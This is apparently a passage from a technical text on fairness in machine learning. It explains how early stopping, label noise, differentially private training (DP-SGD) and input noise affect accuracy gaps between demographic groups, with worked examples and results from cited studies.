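Wrong labels are another reason to stop training. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer network trained with some wrong labels can learn in two stages. It first learns the true pattern, fits all the correctly labelled examples and predicts the true class of the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises some of the wrong labels. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the test error then rises to at least 10%. This bound assumes that the test examples contain noise patterns from the training data, which is unusual.

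The theorem does not involve groups, but it shows why early stopping is risky when a dataset contains both wrong labels and a neglected minority. A network may learn both kinds of example late, so stopping before it memorises the wrong labels may also stop it before it learns the minority's pattern. The training loss alone does not show which of the two the network is fitting.

### Reading validation curves for each group

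Validation data with correct labels can help distinguish these cases. If a group's validation error is still falling, longer training is helping that group. If its training error falls while its validation error rises, the model is probably memorising examples. If both groups' validation errors are falling but the gap between them is widening, stopping would keep the gap smaller but leave both groups with higher error.

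An overall performance curve can hide such changes. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Pythia-6.9b, an open language model, saved during training. The test sentences used a pronoun to reveal the gender of someone with a particular occupation. After about 80,000 training steps, the model became better and more confident when the right answer was "male" than when it was "female". Stopping training at that point would have reduced the difference on their confidence measure from 0.73 to 0.05, but lowered accuracy on a general language benchmark by 1.7%. The researchers checked only gender, and stopping then could have made other disparities worse.

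Small groups also have noisy validation curves. With 100 validation examples and a true error rate of 20%, a group's measured error has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore stops a multi-round training method only when the estimated worst-group accuracy falls more than 1.96 standard deviations below its previous best. For the group above, that would be a fall of about 8 points. With 1,000 examples, it would be about 2.5 points.

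Other fluctuations come from training itself. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that fairness scores kept changing from epoch to epoch long after accuracy had settled, even in a run of 3,000 epochs. The epoch with the smallest gap between groups may have it by chance, so a developer needs separate data to test the chosen model.

With very little data, tuning for the worst group's loss can make that loss higher. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared this approach with tuning for the overall loss. Tuning for the worst group reduced that group's loss with 26,000 training examples, but with 260 it sometimes left the group with a higher loss than tuning for the overall loss did.

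A developer without group labels can use the difference in accuracy between classes to decide when to stop training. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) found that stopping when this difference was smallest led to little or no loss in worst-group accuracy, whereas choosing by average accuracy gave poor results. But equal class accuracies do not guarantee equal group accuracies, because a classifier that relies on the background can be equally accurate on both kinds of bird and still make more errors on birds photographed against an unusual background.

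## Noise added to training to protect privacy

A developer may also add noise during training on purpose, because a trained model can reveal whose records it learned from. In a *membership inference attack*, for example, someone looks for people for whom the model's predictions are unusually confident and guesses that their records were in the training data. Noise makes such guesses less reliable, but it also makes the model less accurate, often by different amounts for different groups.

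### Private gradient descent

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in R] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

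Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out what has become the standard way to train neural networks with this guarantee, *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of b examples and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that is longer than a bound S to length S. It then adds them up, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation zS to every coordinate, and divides by b:

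(1/b)[Σ gᵢ × min(1, S/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

The parameters then move in the opposite direction, as in ordinary gradient descent. Clipping limits how much one person's data can contribute to a step, so noise of a known size can hide that contribution.

Each training step reveals more about the data, and the developer has to keep the total within a chosen privacy budget, ε. Abadi and colleagues developed a more precise way to add up the privacy loss across steps. With batches of 1% of the data, 10,000 steps, a noise multiplier z of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier method. Apart from δ, this limits the change one record can make to the probability of any result to a factor of about 3.5, instead of 11,000.

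For a fixed privacy budget, the noise multiplier must grow roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. Training for longer gives a network more time to learn the minority groups it learns late, but it also requires more noise at every step.

### Why small groups lose more

In the two-average model, privacy noise increases error proportionally more for the smaller group. Suppose there are 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, and outcomes have a variance of 1 within each group. The developer clips each outcome at 5, which changes almost none of them, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each group's total. After dividing by group size, the noise has a variance of 0.00012 in A's average and 0.01 in B's. Sampling error already contributes 0.0011 and 0.01, so the privacy noise raises A's excess error by 11% and doubles B's.

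In general, the variance from sampling is inversely proportional to a group's size, and the variance from privacy noise to the square of its size. Privacy noise also means that ignoring group membership is more accurate in more cases. In this example, separate averages are more accurate than a pooled one only if the true difference between the groups exceeds about 0.15, up from 0.11 without the noise.

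Clipping gradients can hurt a group even without added noise. Suppose a model must make the same prediction for everyone, and the outcome is 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the other 10%. If the loss is half the squared error, each person's gradient is the prediction minus the outcome, and ordinary training settles at the average outcome, 1. Clipping at 1 limits the size of each person's gradient to 1, however wrong the prediction is. Training then settles at about 0.11, which is further from the minority's outcome.

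### The first measurements

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) gave the first evidence of unequal accuracy losses in private neural networks. They trained a network on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at an ε of 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. With clipping alone or noise alone, it recognised 93% of the 8s, so most of the loss came from combining them.

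A rough calculation based on their settings shows why. A batch of 256 images contained about 28 of the 2s and 2.3 of the 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of up to 3 for common digits and 12 for the 8s. The table uses these lengths for individual gradients and assumes that all gradients for one digit point the same way. The clipping bound is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8.

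| | Digit 2 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 28 | 2.3 |
| Total gradient without clipping | 84 | 28 |
| Total gradient with clipping | 28 | 2.3 |
| Ratio to noise without clipping | 105 | 35 |
| Ratio to noise with clipping | 35 | 2.9 |

Without clipping, large gradients partly make up for the small number of 8s. Clipping removes this advantage, and the noise then hides much of the remaining signal. Noise averages out over many steps, but the 8s would need about 144 times as many steps as the 2s to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, and each step uses some of the privacy budget. In the experiment, training for more epochs did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

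Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that private training reduced accuracy more for the smaller group in photographs of faces, where 500 darker-skinned faces joined 29,500 lighter-skinned ones, and in tweets, where 1,000 in African-American English joined 60,000 in Standard American English. Group size was not the only factor. Reptiles were relatively rare in a set of nature photographs, but the private network still classified them well. A private language model predicted the next word worse than an ordinary one for people with moderately large vocabularies, but much better for people with very small ones, because it favoured extremely common words.

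Giving the minority more weight, which helped in some of the earlier cases, is hard to combine with DP-SGD. Clipping largely undoes any weights the developer applies before it, and weights applied afterwards can push one person's contribution above the bound that determines how much noise is needed.

### The feature-to-noise ratio

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses how privately training a network with one hidden layer affects each group. Every input combines a feature that identifies the class with random background. Each of the two classes has one feature for its majority and another for its minority, so there are four subgroups.

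A subgroup's *feature-to-noise ratio* is

F = ‖u‖/σ_n,

where ‖u‖ is the size of its feature and σ_n is the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Two other quantities matter: the subgroup's share of the training data, γ, and a clipping factor,

Λ = S/(‖u‖ + σ_p√d),

where σ_p is the standard deviation of the background and d is its number of dimensions. A smaller Λ means that clipping removes more of the gradient.

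Xu and Chen prove an upper limit on each subgroup's test loss that is the sum of three terms. The first starts at the initial loss and shrinks exponentially as training continues. The second is proportional to 1/(γΛ√n), so it shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. The third comes from the privacy noise and is proportional to 1/(γΛF). More data of the same kind do not remove this third term, and for a fixed privacy budget it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

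A large feature has two opposing effects on the third term, because it raises F but also leads to heavier clipping. Substituting the definitions shows that the term is proportional to

(1/γ)(1 + σ_p√d/‖u‖),

so a larger feature still helps, but with diminishing returns. The researchers also prove a lower limit on the expected loss, in which the privacy term is proportional to 1/(γF²). The table applies both formulas to the four subgroups in their simulation, where σ_p was 0.2 and d was 100. It sets the privacy term for the first subgroup to 1.

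| Subgroup | Feature size | Share of data | Privacy term, upper limit | Privacy term, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, majority | 4 | 44% | 1 | 1 |
| Class 1, minority | 2 | 22% | 2.7 | 8 |
| Class 2, majority | 1.5 | 22% | 3.1 | 14 |
| Class 2, minority | 0.5 | 11% | 13.3 | 256 |

Both limits rank the subgroups in the same order, but they give very different values for how much worse off the smallest subgroup is. The theory is therefore better at predicting which subgroup loses most than how much it loses. In the simulation, subgroups with larger features had lower losses, and the gaps widened as the noise increased.

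The ratio can also differ between people in the same class. When the researchers trained a private network on ordinary handwritten digits, it mostly misclassified the poorly written ones. In another test, they added a border around each image and shrank the digit to fit. Accuracy fell from 97% without a border to 86% with the widest one. The drop is consistent with the theory, but smaller digits could be harder to recognise even without privacy noise.

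Training first on public data, without privacy noise, can reduce the number of private steps and so the damage from noise. But the public data must resemble the private data. Xu and Chen pre-trained a ResNet-18 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and then trained it privately on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 37% at a rotation of 67.5 degrees.

### Results that depend on training settings

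Private training does not always widen the gap between groups. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested a 2023 claim by de Oliveira and colleagues that the disparity arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. They tried up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, activation function, optimiser and clipping bound on each of six datasets, with ε = 5.

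The table shows five of the datasets. "Reused" means private training with the best settings for ordinary training, except for the clipping bound. "Tuned" means private training with its own best settings. The gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset (groups compared) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reused | Accuracy, tuned | Gap, ordinary | Gap, reused | Gap, tuned |
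|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (sex) | 85.6% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| COMPAS rearrest (sex) | 65.3% | 54.6% | 64.8% | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Employment (vision difficulty) | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CelebA faces (eyeglasses) | 96.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Digits (2s and rare 8s) | 97.8% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

With reused settings, private training significantly widened the gap for income, rearrest, faces and digits, but not for employment or the sixth dataset, which covers law graduates' bar exams. On the bar exam data, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 82.4% but the gap hardly changed. Tuning the settings improved accuracy on all six datasets and removed the extra gap for rearrest, but not for faces or digits, so poor settings explain only some of the disparity.

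Across all settings, the most common result on most datasets was lower accuracy and a wider gap between groups. But on every dataset, some settings avoided at least one of these effects. On the income, rearrest and face datasets, settings with lower overall accuracy generally had larger gaps. A developer who tunes a private model for accuracy may therefore narrow the gap without aiming to, although trying many settings on the same people's data reveals more about them.

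The result also depended on the measure. For income, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For employment, it widened the gap in AUC but not the gap in accuracy. These comparisons rest on five training runs each, and Demelius and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of the statistically significant differences may be due to chance.

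A variant called DPSGD-Global-Adapt scales all gradients down by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones, which better preserves the direction of the batch's total gradient. With tuned settings, it narrowed the accuracy gap on the face and digit datasets but not on the other four.

### When noise in the inputs widens or narrows the gap

A developer can also protect privacy by adding noise to people's inputs instead of the gradients. Nichani and colleagues studied this using Chernoff information, which measures how well a group's inputs separate its two outcomes. Like Dutta and colleagues, they assumed that each group has its own classifier and that both outcomes are equally common.

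If a group has one normally distributed input, with variance V and averages a distance d apart for the two outcomes, adding noise of variance η² reduces its Chernoff information from d²/(8V) to

d²/(8(V + η²)).

Both groups therefore become harder to classify. How the difference between them changes depends on which group loses information faster. Let A be the group with the larger distance, so d_A > d_B.

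If V_B/V_A is between (d_B/d_A)² and d_B/d_A, the difference widens with a little noise and shrinks with a lot. Group B starts with less information than group A, but its inputs vary much less, so a little noise blurs them more.

If V_B/V_A is below (d_B/d_A)², group B has more information than A before noise is added, because its inputs vary so little. Noise quickly reduces this advantage until the two groups are equal, and more noise puts A slightly ahead.

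If V_B/V_A is above d_B/d_A, group B starts with less information and A loses information faster. The difference narrows steadily but never reaches zero.

The table uses the paper's parameters for each case. The error rates follow from these parameters for the most accurate classifier in each group, and are not from the paper.

| Difference in Chernoff information | Noise variance | Size of difference | Error in A | Error in B |
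|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widens at first | 0 | 1.26 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| | 1 | 3.88 | 0.08% | 7.4% |
| Closes quickly | 0 | 11.10 | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| | 2 | 0.01 | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Narrows steadily | 0 | 4.89 | 0.06% | 20.2% |
| | 1 | 2.10 | 1.8% | 33.4% |

Nichani and colleagues found that when the difference closed quickly, some classifiers trained with noise were fairer than equally accurate classifiers trained without it. They call this "free fairness", but the result depends on which classifiers they compared. Noise can lead a particular training method to a fairer rule, but it cannot make new combinations of accuracy and fairness possible, because a developer with the original inputs could always add the noise and then apply the same rule.

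In the last two rows, the difference in Chernoff information falls by more than half, but the error gap widens from 20 points to almost 32. Chernoff information relates to errors on a logarithmic scale, so the measure improves when A's tiny error rate becomes many times larger, even if B's rises by more percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that their measure reflects the ratio of error rates more than the difference. They also found that in this case fairness improved too slowly to make up for the loss of accuracy.

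On census income records with six numerical inputs, the noise had little effect on the disparity between men and women. In an experiment with digits, where one group contained 3s and 4s and the other 7s and 9s, the disparity between the groups fell steadily as the noise increased.

### How a gap closes

A gap can close because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group gets worse, which is called levelling down. In the case above where noise almost eliminated the gap, it did so by levelling down. B's error rose from nearly zero to 20%, and A's also rose slightly.

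Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, found similar effects in smaller subgroups, defined by both group and true outcome. They compared ordinary models with private ones, including random forests and networks trained with DP-SGD, on ten versions of six real datasets and on one simulated dataset. Most fairness measures improved in the private models, but they attribute much of the improvement to lower accuracy in both groups.

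In data on bank customers, for example, private training reduced a network's accuracy for people with the favourable outcome by 49 points among those under 25 and 44 points among older customers. For people with the unfavourable outcome, it raised accuracy by 13 and 4 points respectively. The noise apparently made the network more likely to predict the unfavourable outcome, which was much more common in these data. Such a model treats the age groups more alike mainly because it correctly predicts few favourable outcomes in either. However, when the researchers first reweighted the data for fairness, private training changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every subgroup.

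The effect of size is clearer in the simulated data. A private random forest was 25 points less accurate than an ordinary one for the smallest subgroup, which was about 2% of the data. Accuracy for the other three subgroups changed by about 2 points or less. In the real datasets, accuracy usually fell most for people with the favourable outcome in both demographic groups, so the size of the demographic group alone cannot explain the losses.

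Small subgroups also had the most privacy to gain, because membership inference attacks worked best on them when no noise was added. Each person in a small group contributes a larger share of what the model learns about that group. For most subgroups, private training brought the attacks' success rate close to 50%, the same as guessing. Because a small group's pattern appears in only a few people's data, noise that hides each person's data also hides the pattern.

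Private training does not have to make a model worse. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that clipping and noise are both standard regularisation techniques and can reduce overfitting. In the COMPAS experiment by Demelius and colleagues, the tuned private model had an AUC of 70.4%, compared with 69.8% for the non-private model, and its gap in AUC between men and women was no larger.

In the same experiment, the accuracy gap fell from 4.9 to 2.7 points while overall accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.8%. The effect on each group depends on whether the models were more accurate for women or for men, which these figures do not show. Women made up about 18% of the data. If the models were more accurate for women, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for women and 0.2 for men, so the gap narrowed without benefiting either group. If the models were more accurate for men, accuracy rose by 1.3 points for women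 and fell by 1 point for men. To tell which happened, a developer needs each group's accuracy with and without the noise.
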